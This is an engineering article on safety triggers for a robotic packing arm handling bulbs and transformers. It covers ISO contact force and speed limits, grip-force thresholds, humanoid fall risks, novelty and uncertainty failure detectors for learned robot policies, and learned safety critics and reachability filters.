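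Suppose the moving parts of the packing arm weigh 10 kilograms. In the specification, m_R is half the moving mass plus the load, so it is 5 kilograms for an empty arm. For a hand that is free to move, μ = (5 × 0.6)/5.6 = 0.54 kilograms, and v = 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second. A hand trapped against a box cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_R.

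| Situation | μ | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arm, free hand | 0.54 kg | 280 N | 1.40 m/s |
| Empty arm, trapped hand, first half-second | 5 kg | 280 N | 0.46 m/s |
| Empty arm, trapped hand, lasting contact | 5 kg | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Arm with 2 kg transformer, free hand | 0.55 kg | 280 N | 1.38 m/s |
| Arm with 2 kg transformer, trapped hand, lasting contact | 7 kg | 140 N | 0.19 m/s |

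The transformer hardly affects the permitted speed when the hand is free, because the light hand moves out of the way. If the hand is trapped, the permitted speed falls to a sixth of the free-hand figure. The packing arm's hazard list includes a worker reaching into the box under the gripper, so the team should use the figures for a trapped hand. These are lower than the common rule of thumb of 0.25 metres per second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that the final draft of the revised standard has a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below that speed counts as safe.

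ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) defines "transient" contact, which has the higher force limit, as contact in which the body part is not clamped and can recoil. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the specification elsewhere also describes transient contact as short. A builder could therefore class a brief blow to a trapped hand as transient and use the free-hand speed of 1.4 metres per second.

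The arm needs a speed limit to keep the blow tolerable and a force trigger to end the squeeze that follows. In the same spring model, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds after contact, which is 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 13 for the trapped one. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured a median of 0.22 seconds between contact and standstill on a UR10e, a common industrial arm, so the blow is over long before the arm stops.

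### How well the rule predicts real forces

Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a fixed measuring device. At a speed meant to keep the force on a trapped hand within 280 newtons, one arm, a Techman TM5, struck with 427 newtons. With the device set up to represent a person's back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) found that the force can more than double from one part of an arm's workspace to another. The force was greater near the base and at lower heights, where the packing arm's boxes are likely to stand.

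The formula is therefore a starting point, and a team should measure the force wherever contact is likely. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that these measurements take about five hours for three contact points and two body parts. The team must repeat them after every change to the installation.

The rule can also make a robot very slow. For a UR10e, Rustler and colleagues calculate limits of 0.13 metres per second for clamping and 0.26 for a brief impact. They also tried running the arm faster and using the formula in reverse, to calculate the force of each contact from the speed and effective mass of the part that touched something. The controller stopped the arm only if that force exceeded the limit. At 0.6 metres per second, a mock packing task took 8 seconds with this method, compared with 14.5 seconds when the arm stopped at every touch.

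Their evidence for safety is weaker. In 60 clamping impacts at 0.4 metres per second, the force averaged about 117 newtons after a correction for foam padding, below the 140-newton limit. But the standard deviation was 53 newtons, so many individual impacts probably exceeded the limit. The method also requires the controller to identify which part of the arm made contact, since neighbouring parts can have different effective masses.

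A robot can regain speed more safely by slowing down only when somebody is near. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the contact-speed rule applies only when that person is within a set radius. The packing arm already needs a scanner or light curtain to detect the worker who reaches into the box.

### Limits by phase and direction

People can tolerate far more force than the goods in this warehouse can. A limit of 140 newtons protects a hand but still allows the gripper to crush any bulb. Lowering the limit to 10 newtons would protect the bulb, but that is too little force to grip a transformer. The packing arm therefore needs different limits for different phases of the job, and for different directions within a phase.

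The table gives a possible set of limits, estimated for an imaginary arm with 2-kilogram transformers. The fingertip sensors measure grip force, and the other readings come from the wrist.

| Phase | Direction | Normal force | Trigger fires | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an empty gripper | Any | Near 0 N | Above 10 N | Stop and retreat |
| Gripping a bulb | Between the fingers | 5–6 N | Above 8 N | Stop closing, open slightly |
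| Gripping a transformer | Between the fingers | 20 N | Above 30 N | Stop closing, keep hold |
| Carrying a transformer | Vertical | 20 N (its weight) | Above 25 N | Stop, keep hold |
| Carrying a transformer | Vertical | 20 N (its weight) | Below 15 N | Lower the load, tighten the grip |
| Carrying a transformer | Sideways | 2 N (speeding up at 1 m/s²) | Above 10 N | Stop, keep hold |
| Lowering a transformer into its box | Vertical | 20 N, falling to 0 as the box takes the weight | Box pushes up on the gripper with more than 10 N | Stop lowering |

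A force reading that is too low can also be a warning. If the wrist sensor measures only 12 newtons while the arm carries a transformer, the load may be resting on something or slipping.

A team has to break fragile objects to find out how much force they can withstand. Brouwer and colleagues drove their robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each cracked or buckled, three times each. They averaged the highest forces and rounded up, which gave limits of 6 newtons for a single point of contact and 26 newtons for the net force on the arm. The demonstrator's warning, set at 80% of each limit, therefore came on at 4.8 and 20.8 newtons. Both limits were needed because the net force does not show how hard each of several contacts presses. However, an average breaking force is too high for a safety limit because some objects break below it, so a team should start from the weakest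 object it has tested.

The trigger must also fire early enough for the fingers to stop. If an object has stiffness K and the fingers close at speed v, stopping a time t after the reading, the force rises by another K·v·t after the trigger fires. The bulb's stiffness is 10 newtons per millimetre, so if the fingers close at 20 millimetres per second and take 0.02 seconds to stop, this overshoot is 4 newtons, and a trigger set at 8 newtons lets the force reach 12. Lowering the trigger to 6 newtons would put it at the normal grip force and cause constant false alarms. Closing at 5 millimetres per second cuts the overshoot to 1 newton, so the trigger can stay at 8.

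These limits depend on the controller knowing what the arm is holding. If the policy identifies the object, a single mistake can make the arm grip too hard and also raise the limit that should have stopped it. The packing arm should identify the object from a scanned label or the order list, check that against the width of the finger opening, and use the bulb's limit whenever the two don't match.

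### What force and speed limits miss

A robot can cause harm without any contact force on its arm. A transformer dropped from the gripper can break someone's foot, but the wrist sensor registers only that the load is gone. ISO's 2016 specification tells builders to assess the loss of a workpiece, ejected parts and high temperatures separately.

Force below the limit can also cause damage if it lasts. An arm that leans on a carton with 8 newtons for a minute never reaches the 10-newton limit, but the cardboard may slowly give way. A second, lower limit for lasting contact, such as 5 newtons for more than two seconds while the gripper is empty, would catch this.

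Force limits leave a serious gap for sharp objects, because injury depends on pressure as well as force. The edge of a broken bulb may touch a hundredth as much skin as a rounded finger pad, so the same force produces a hundred times the pressure. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification covers only blunt contact. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is still an acceptable application. The same question applies to the packing arm after any breakage, so it should stop and wait for a person to clear the glass.

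Even a gentle robot arm can still be dangerous because of its load and surroundings. *What You Don't Know About Collaborative Robots CAN Hurt You* (Meister, 2020) lists fingers caught in the gripper, hands crushed between a part and its fixture, and hot surfaces.

Sensors also drift. If temperature changes shift a fingertip sensor's zero point by 3 newtons, it may read 6 when the true grip is 9, and the bulb's trigger does not fire. The controller can reset the zero whenever the gripper is open and empty, but a reset during contact would make the sensor read that contact force as zero. Lifting a transformer of known weight is a good daily check of the wrist sensor.

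### Stopping a robot that can fall over

Most industrial arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power fails. Cutting power to the packing arm is therefore fairly safe, as long as the gripper stays closed without power and no one is trapped.

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report by John Keilman, carried by Mint. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". An 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 700 joules when it falls. In the spring model of the contact-speed rule, a hand can absorb about half a joule before the force exceeds 280 newtons.

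Makers have tried several ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling over. The German company Neura Robotics says that after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, its 176-pound humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5 watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. A sitting robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but sitting down takes time and working motors, so the robot has to begin before the power fails. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics there to keep the centre of mass low.

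A trigger for a humanoid needs a different response for each state the robot can be in. If the robot is standing and its motors work, it can sit down or step away from people. If it is sitting, the controller can cut the power. An ISO expert panel is examining what happens when humanoids lose stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. For now, Agility's robots at one auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

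## Novelty and uncertainty estimates

A force limit works only for dangers that an engineer has foreseen. A loose strap that catches on the packing arm's gripper pulls with almost no force until the arm lifts, and no team can write a limit for every object that might turn up in a warehouse. Novelty and uncertainty estimates can catch dangers that nobody foresaw because they don't need a list of possible dangers. Engineers can also build them without examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect and never cover every case.

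### Disagreement among copies of a policy

One way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble and compare its members' actions. The members are copies of the policy that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. They learn nearly the same action where the data are plentiful, but their actions can differ where the data are sparse.

Suppose three copies control the packing arm, and each outputs a sideways and a downward speed for the gripper in centimetres per second.

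| Scene | Sideways speeds | Downward speeds | Average action | Variances | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb in its usual tray | 10, 11, 12 | 4, 5, 6 | 11 sideways, 5 down | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Bulb with a strap across it | 4, 11, 18 | 2, 5, 8 | 11 sideways, 5 down | 32.7 and 6 | 33.2 |

The average action is the same in both scenes, so the arm would move identically. Only the spread reveals that the strap is unfamiliar.

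The last column is the doubt score that Kelly and colleagues used with their human gate. They compute the covariance matrix C of the copies' outputs for an observation o and take its diagonal, which holds the variance of each output. The doubt is the length of that list of variances:

d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

For the strap, this gives √(32.7² + 6²) = 33.2. Doubling every disagreement quadruples the doubt, because variance is calculated from squared differences. If the outputs have different units, a team should rescale them first, or a speed in centimetres per second will far outweigh an angle in radians.

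Doubt measures unfamiliarity, and treating it as a measure of danger requires a further assumption. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that experts stay away from dangerous states, so a state unlike any in the demonstrations is more likely to be close to danger. The method lets the policy act only if its variance is low (the doubt rule) and its action is close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule). While the packing arm's operator is only watching, there is no expert action to compare with, so only the doubt rule can be used.

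The doubt rule did better than the discrepancy rule in tests by Menda and colleagues. On a simulated pendulum, they used ten networks and set both rules to let the policy act in the same number of states. The doubt rule permitted states close to the training data, while the discrepancy rule permitted a scattered set that included dangerous states where the policy and the expert happened to agree. On a simulated running robot with five networks, the doubt rule also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training. That test scored distance run, so it is only weak evidence about safety.

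### A threshold learned from takeovers

Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing the doubt threshold. Kelly and colleagues derived the threshold from the human driver's behaviour. Each time the driver took control, their system logged the policy's doubt. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the latest takeovers come from policies that most resemble the final one.

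In a simulated test of the threshold, the finished policy started in awkward positions, with the nearest obstacle in each lane less than 8 metres ahead. Doubt was below the threshold in some of these positions and above it in others.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

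Collisions were about 12 times rarer and road departures about 20 times rarer when the car started below the threshold. In 40 random road layouts, the threshold was close to the best possible value for telling free road from obstacles and roadside.

These are good results for a score that needs no model of the road. But Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, and left an automatic gate to future work. The networks' inputs also included the distances to the lane edges and the nearest cars, so they always had the information needed to recognise the danger. The packing arm's policy may have no such input for grip force.

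The threshold has a more serious flaw for catching what the operator misses, because it is fitted to a log that contains only moments when the operator acted. If the operator doesn't notice that the robot is gripping a bulb too tightly, there is no takeover and the log has no entry. Suppose doubt is about 25 when operators take over and about 8 when they overlook a tight grip. A threshold of 25 would fit the log well but catch none of the overlooked grips, and a longer log would not reveal the problem.

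A threshold set at the mean also misses some of the logged takeovers. If the last four takeovers had doubts of 10, 14, 16 and 60, the threshold would be 25, and the trigger would have missed three of the four. A threshold at a low percentile of the log would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. To cover hazards the operator misses, a team has to record the doubt at hazards detected in another way, such as by a force-sensor alarm or the discovery of a cracked bulb at inspection.

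Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, adds that the normal spread of an ensemble is hard to predict, so a threshold chosen in advance tends to be wrong. Kobayashi still chooses the threshold first, but then penalises the networks during training if any of them differs from the expert's action by more than the threshold. This gives the threshold a clear meaning on the training data, but the data still lacks examples of overlooked hazards.

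### Scores for generative policies

Many current policies, including most VLAs, are generative, meaning they refine random noise into a short plan of movements. Their size makes them poorly suited to ensembles. For example, π0.5, a widely used VLA, has 3.6 billion parameters, and running five copies would take about five times the computing of one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a substitute that needs less computing. It makes small changes to the weights of a single VLA and measures how much the model's actions differ.

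Variance is also a poor signal for generative policies, because a scene can have several good solutions. If half the demonstrations approach a bulb from the left and half from the right, a sound policy will produce both plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) found that the variance of a policy's sampled actions caught only 26% of failures when two simulated robots had to close a box.

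Another approach is to learn what the robot observes during successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, presented a framework called FAIL-Detect and compared nine scores. Two did best overall:

- **logpZO** uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into standard random noise, a cloud of points around zero. At run time, the network converts each new observation in the same way. A familiar observation should land inside the cloud and an unfamiliar one far outside, so the score is the squared distance from zero.
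- **Random network distillation** uses one network with fixed random weights and another that learns to imitate its outputs on data from successful runs. The imitation is accurate on familiar inputs and gets worse on new ones, so the score is the imitation error.

Xu and colleagues tested these scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a builder has to choose a score before seeing the results. The alarms often coincided with events that an attentive operator would also have seen, such as a part slipping from the gripper.

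*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) added a score for the actions. Its detector, FIPER, applies random network distillation to the policy's internal encoding of the robot's observations. To score the actions, it samples a batch of plans at each step and measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups.

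Suppose half the plans move the gripper 10 centimetres left and half move it 10 centimetres right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, but the plans form only two groups, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over eight positions from 7 centimetres left to 7 centimetres right, the variance falls to 21 and the entropy rises to 3 bits. Entropy correctly ranks the scattered plans as more uncertain.

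FIPER adds up each score over recent steps, so one odd picture does not cause an alarm. It sets the thresholds by conformal calibration, a statistical method that here needs only successful runs. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They compared an alarm that needs both scores to be high with an alarm that needs only one.

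| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Changes during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high | Changes during the run | 100% | 95% |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

FIPER uses the first of these settings. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" condition where a failure could injure people or damage expensive items. On the packing arm, that condition would interrupt more than half of the successful runs, even with a constant threshold. That many interruptions are tolerable only if the alarm slows the arm instead of stopping it.

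### A detector for VLAs

Römer and colleagues tested policies that each did a single task. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for VLAs that have been fine-tuned for a particular job. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is high.

**Feature distance** compares the VLA's internal state with its training data. Just before the last layer, the model represents each planned action as a long list of numbers called features. After training, engineers pass the data through the model once more and record the features' mean μ and covariance Σ. At run time, the score for a list of features f is the squared Mahalanobis distance

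(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

which measures each deviation against the normal variation. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.16 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10. The detector uses the largest distance among the planned actions. It also feeds the model the same starting noise each time, so that the randomness of the policy does not disturb the score.

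**Plan disagreement** measures how far a VLA's new plan departs from its previous one. The robot executes only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new plan. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three moments and the new plan puts it at 11, 13 and 15. The average gap is 1 centimetre. The detector divides this by the 4 centimetres the gripper travels in the new plan, because a gap matters more in slow, precise work, and gets a score of 0.25. If the new plan reverses direction and puts the gripper at 6, 4 and 2, the average gap is 8 centimetres and the score is 2. The detector smooths the score over time because sound policies also change their plans occasionally.

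The two calculations together add only 1–2% to the model's response time. Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on π0.5 and a smaller VLA, X-VLA, in a large simulated benchmark and in six real tasks with about 80 runs per policy. The table gives the results for five of the real tasks.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
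| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

For the sixth task, Cups, the paper reports the same figures for both models (96% caught, 8% false alarms). One set is probably a copying error, because the models' threshold-free scores on this task differ widely (0.93 and 0.63).

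The two scores detect different failures. With X-VLA, feature distance alone caught 7% of the failures in Blocks and 96% in Drawer, while plan disagreement caught 47% in Blocks and 40% in Drawer. Plan disagreement works well when the robot makes jerky movements. Feature distance tends to do better when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt, and it often gives an earlier warning.

The wide range from 33% to 100% suggests that a threshold set for one job may not work for another. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from only 20 successful runs, and they point out that a single unusual run can raise it and cause many misses.

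None of these experiments measured what a human supervisor would miss. The catch rates cover all kinds of task failures, including many that an operator would notice at once, so the catch rate on failures an operator would miss is unknown for all three detectors.

### Familiar but dangerous

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which both the features and the plans stay consistent. For example, a VLA may confidently stop halfway through a job, or smoothly perform a different task from the one it was given. They also warn that the detector alone is not enough to make a robot safe around people.

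Agia measured how large this gap can be using STAC, a detector that compares many sampled plans from one step with those from the next. When policies mostly failed by stalling or drifting off course while their plans remained consistent, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. A vision-language model that assessed the robot's progress from video raised this to 93%, with a 7% increase in false positives. But a video model would not see a crushed bulb any better than the operator does.

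A policy can also have low uncertainty about a dangerous action because the people who demonstrated the task did the same thing. If several copies of a policy were trained on the bulb recordings that Avdiu and colleagues collected without touch feedback, they would all predict the crushing grip, and the estimated uncertainty would be close to zero.

Even careful teachers sometimes have to pass through states close to danger. Menda and colleagues call these "bottleneck" states and name them as a weakness of their assumption that unfamiliar means risky. If the packing arm lowers each bulb into a carton a few millimetres from its neighbours, every demonstration contains that state, so one of the riskiest moments of the job gets one of the highest familiarity scores. Menda and colleagues also note that the doubt rule does not limit how far the policy's action may differ from the expert's in a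 familiar state.

Missing inputs make the problem worse. If the policy receives only camera images and joint positions, a safe grip and a crushing grip can produce the same observation. The uncertainty estimate, features and plans are then also the same, so no threshold can separate the two grips. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or sound to improve detection. If the inputs included a fingertip sensor and the demonstrations used 5 to 6 newtons, a 9-newton grip would look unfamiliar. But for a known hazard like this one, the fixed force limit is a simpler way to detect it.

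Calibrating on "successful" runs can also hide hazards. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and VLA-FAIL all set their thresholds on runs that completed the task, but the benchmark by Fan and colleagues showed that many such runs break safety rules. If a robot cracks a bulb but still gets it into its box, a threshold based on that run treats the cracking as normal. A team should therefore remove runs with excessive force or damaged goods before training or calibrating a novelty estimate.

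### New but harmless

The opposite error is an alarm about something the policy can handle. For example, new print on the cartons or low evening sun changes the picture without making the job more dangerous.

In Agia's box-closing test, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs under unfamiliar conditions. Three detectors that measured how far the encoded images were from familiar ones raised false alarms in all of those successful runs, while STAC did so in about 7% of them. Measuring distance worked well in another of Agia's tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, because the unfamiliar states there happened to be the ones where the policy failed.

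Xu and colleagues had similar trouble on their real robot. In one test they gave it a green towel instead of the white and grey ones in its training data, and in another a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. With alarm thresholds set on familiar runs, most methods became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues say that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is reasonable for quality control, but a slow fold is not dangerous. New thresholds for each setting helped, but calculating them requires successful runs in that setting first.

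False alarms are less disruptive when the trigger's response is mild. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that scores how unfamiliar the pictures and instructions are, then chooses whether to act, reason further or refuse to act. A partly unfamiliar scene leads to more reasoning instead of a halt.

A novelty alarm might still come too late for the packing arm. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER raised its correct alarms after 30% of the maximum run length on average, but they count from the start of the run, not from the start of the trouble. Smoothing also adds a delay. In VLA-FAIL, each new plan comparison counts for a tenth of the smoothed score, so after a sudden, lasting rise in the comparisons, the score needs seven new plans to rise halfway to its new level. If the arm replans twice a second, that takes 3.5 of the 5 seconds available before the strap causes harm.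 Feature distance is the better choice here because it needs no smoothing.

The arm could check feature distance just before each lift, when a pause does little harm, and call the operator if the score is high. But a high score means only that something is unfamiliar, and the strap is on the hazard list because operators see it without recognising the danger. The alert should therefore show the current picture beside one from a normal lift, so the operator can see what has changed.

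## Learned safety critics

A safety critic learns from how situations turned out, so it can catch dangerous moments that occur in every demonstration, such as lowering a bulb next to another one. A novelty estimate gives these moments a low score. The critic also takes the proposed action as an input, so it can give a fast lift a worse score than a slow one from the same starting position.

### How a critic learns from outcomes

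Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a critic on recorded steps, each with a label c that is 1 if harm occurs at that step and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted chance of harm after action a in state s. The training rule is

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the robot's next action, E is the average over what may happen, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. Harm itself has the value 1. Every other state takes its value from the states that follow it, so each round of training passes the news of harm one step further back.

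Suppose the packing arm has gripped a transformer at one end. After the lift, half the runs end safely, which counts as 0. In the other half the load starts to twist, and every twisting load falls. With γ = 0.9 and all values starting at 0, the rule gives:

| Round | Gripped at one end | Lifted | Twisting | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 1 |
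| 4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value for "lifted" is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405, and the value for "gripped at one end" is 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.36. A trigger with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore fire before the lift, while the arm can still let go and grip the transformer in the middle. A limit on wrist torque could not fire until the arm took the weight.

The true chance of a drop from the first state is 0.5, but the discount lowers the critic's score to 0.36. The effect is much larger in a real controller, which may make 15 decisions a second. At that rate, a drop two seconds away is 30 steps away. With γ = 0.9, even a certain drop would score only 0.04, and with γ = 0.99 it would score 0.74. A team should choose the discount to suit the warning time it needs.

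In practice the critic is a neural network, because a robot never visits exactly the same state twice.

### A critic of task success

The best-known trigger of this kind learned from success instead of harm. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trained a critic Q_G to estimate the discounted chance that the robot reaches its goal, and defined

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a).

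The robot calls the operator if the critic's estimate of the next action's risk exceeds one threshold, or if the novelty of the state, measured by ensemble disagreement, exceeds another. The novelty check covers unfamiliar states, where the critic is unreliable, and the risk check covers familiar states that demand precision, where novelty is low.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues trained a policy with each method and then tested each policy 100 times without help.

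| Who or what starts a takeover in training | Successes out of 100 | Operator's actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (recordings only) | 24 | – |
| The operator (human gate) | 57 | 20.3 |
| Risk alone | 49 | 35.1 |
| Novelty alone | 49 | 7.8 |
| Novelty or risk | 73 | 43.6 |

The combination did much better than either signal alone. However, the operator steered for about twice as many steps as under the human gate, and the extra corrections may explain part of the gain. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the combination did only slightly better than the human gate, succeeding in 12 of 15 trials compared with 10.

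Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the human gate, participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the human gate. Automatic requests for help can evidently make up for divided attention, which is one of the causes on the packing arm's hazard list.

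None of these results concerns physical harm. A crushing grip gets a low risk score if it still delivers the bulb to its box. An empty grasp is harmless but gets a high score because the goal is now further away. Even a run that is going well can get a high risk score when the goal is distant. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a certain success 100 steps away has a discounted chance of 0.37, so its risk score is 0.63.

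### A critic of the operator's takeovers

Another option is to train the critic to predict when the operator would take over. AIM, a method from Cai and colleagues, assigns a value of −1 to the expert's action at each state where the expert acted. The robot's action at the same state gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. A second training rule passes these values back to earlier states, so that the robot can ask for help before it goes wrong.

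Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In simulated driving, with 2,000 steps of expert attention for each method, the policy trained with AIM completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's policy and 61% for the human gate's.

Cai and colleagues designed AIM for cases that the uncertainty score missed, such as the car that turned suddenly. AIM instead learns by comparing the robot's action with the expert's.

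The comparison works only if the expert is right, which Cai and colleagues assume. The expert in their experiments was a trained neural network, and they ran no tests with people.

If the packing arm's operator never takes over because of a tight grip, AIM gets no label marking that grip as a problem. The labels can also be reversed. If an operator without touch feedback takes over to correct the arm's aim and then crushes the bulb, the crushing grip gets the value −1, meaning no help needed. If the policy proposes a gentle grip instead, that grip gets +1, and the trigger fires on the safe action.

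A critic trained on takeovers therefore misses the dangers the operator misses, but one trained on sensed harm won't necessarily do so. The table shows how five sources of labels would record two hazards on the packing arm.

| Source of the label | A bulb cracks but reaches its box | The shoulder motor overheats during a successful lift |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Safe | Safe |
| Operator's takeovers | Safe | Safe |
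| A person who reviews the video later | Harmful, if the crack is visible | Safe |
| Fingertip force above 10 N | Harmful | Safe |
| Motor temperature above its limit | Safe | Harmful |

Even sensed labels cover only what the sensor measures, so a team should check each source against its hazard list.

### Critics trained on harm

In *Recovery RL*, the label c marks physical events such as hitting an obstacle or toppling a block. The system has a task policy and a recovery policy. If the critic's value for the task policy's next action exceeds a threshold, the robot instead executes an action from the recovery policy, which has learned to lower that value.

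Thananjeyan and colleagues compared this system with five earlier methods, scoring each by its ratio of task successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, the system's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. On a real surgical robot that steered around obstacles using an overhead camera, its ratio was about three times higher.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. On the packing arm, that would work only for hazards that leave the operator enough time to take control.

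### Asking whether harm is still avoidable

The critic in *Recovery RL* estimates the chance of harm under the robot's current behaviour. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, asks whether the robot could still avoid harm if it responded as well as possible. It needs a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative once harm has occurred. The value of a state is

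V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way.

Suppose the packing arm swings a transformer towards a post and needs 0.3 metres to brake. The margin is the distance to the post. At 0.5 metres, full braking leaves 0.2 metres to spare, so V = 0.2. At 0.2 metres, the margin is still positive, but the arm is 0.1 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so V = −0.1. The arm can no longer avoid the collision at that point, so a trigger has to fire before V reaches zero.

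This calculation requires a model f of what each action does. Engineers can write one for a swinging arm but not for a bag of loose sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned the model from data and built a "latent safety filter" in four steps:

1. They trained a world model, which compresses the camera pictures into a list of numbers z (the latent state) and predicts how z changes after an action.
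2. They labelled pictures as safe or failed and trained a classifier on z. Its output serves as the margin ℓ.
3. They computed V by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model imagined, so this step caused no further spills. The same step produces a safety policy that picks the action with the highest V.
4. At run time, the world model predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If its V is above a small positive threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

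In a test of the filter on a real robot arm, the arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. Fifteen runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference for the weak policy is large.

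The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm. It overrode the operator's movement when they pulled the bag's closed end up sharply, and it slowed the arm when they swung the bag from side to side. These demonstrations included no count of successes, but they show that a trigger can stay active during a takeover, when the packing arm's operator is most likely to crush a bulb.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared the two kinds of critic in simulation. In 50 trials per method, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them.

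| Filter | Runs with a toppled block | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% |
| Chance-of-harm critic, threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Chance-of-harm critic, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability critic | 20% | 0% |

The chance-of-harm critic was very sensitive to its threshold. In one illustrated run, the reachability critic marked the blocks' fall as certain 14 steps before they were down.

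A latent safety filter also supplies a corrective action, which matters when stopping the robot would not prevent the hazard, such as when a transformer is sliding out of the gripper. But switching suddenly between the task policy and the safety policy can disrupt the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a filter that corrects the action smoothly instead and completes the task twice as often as filters that switch.

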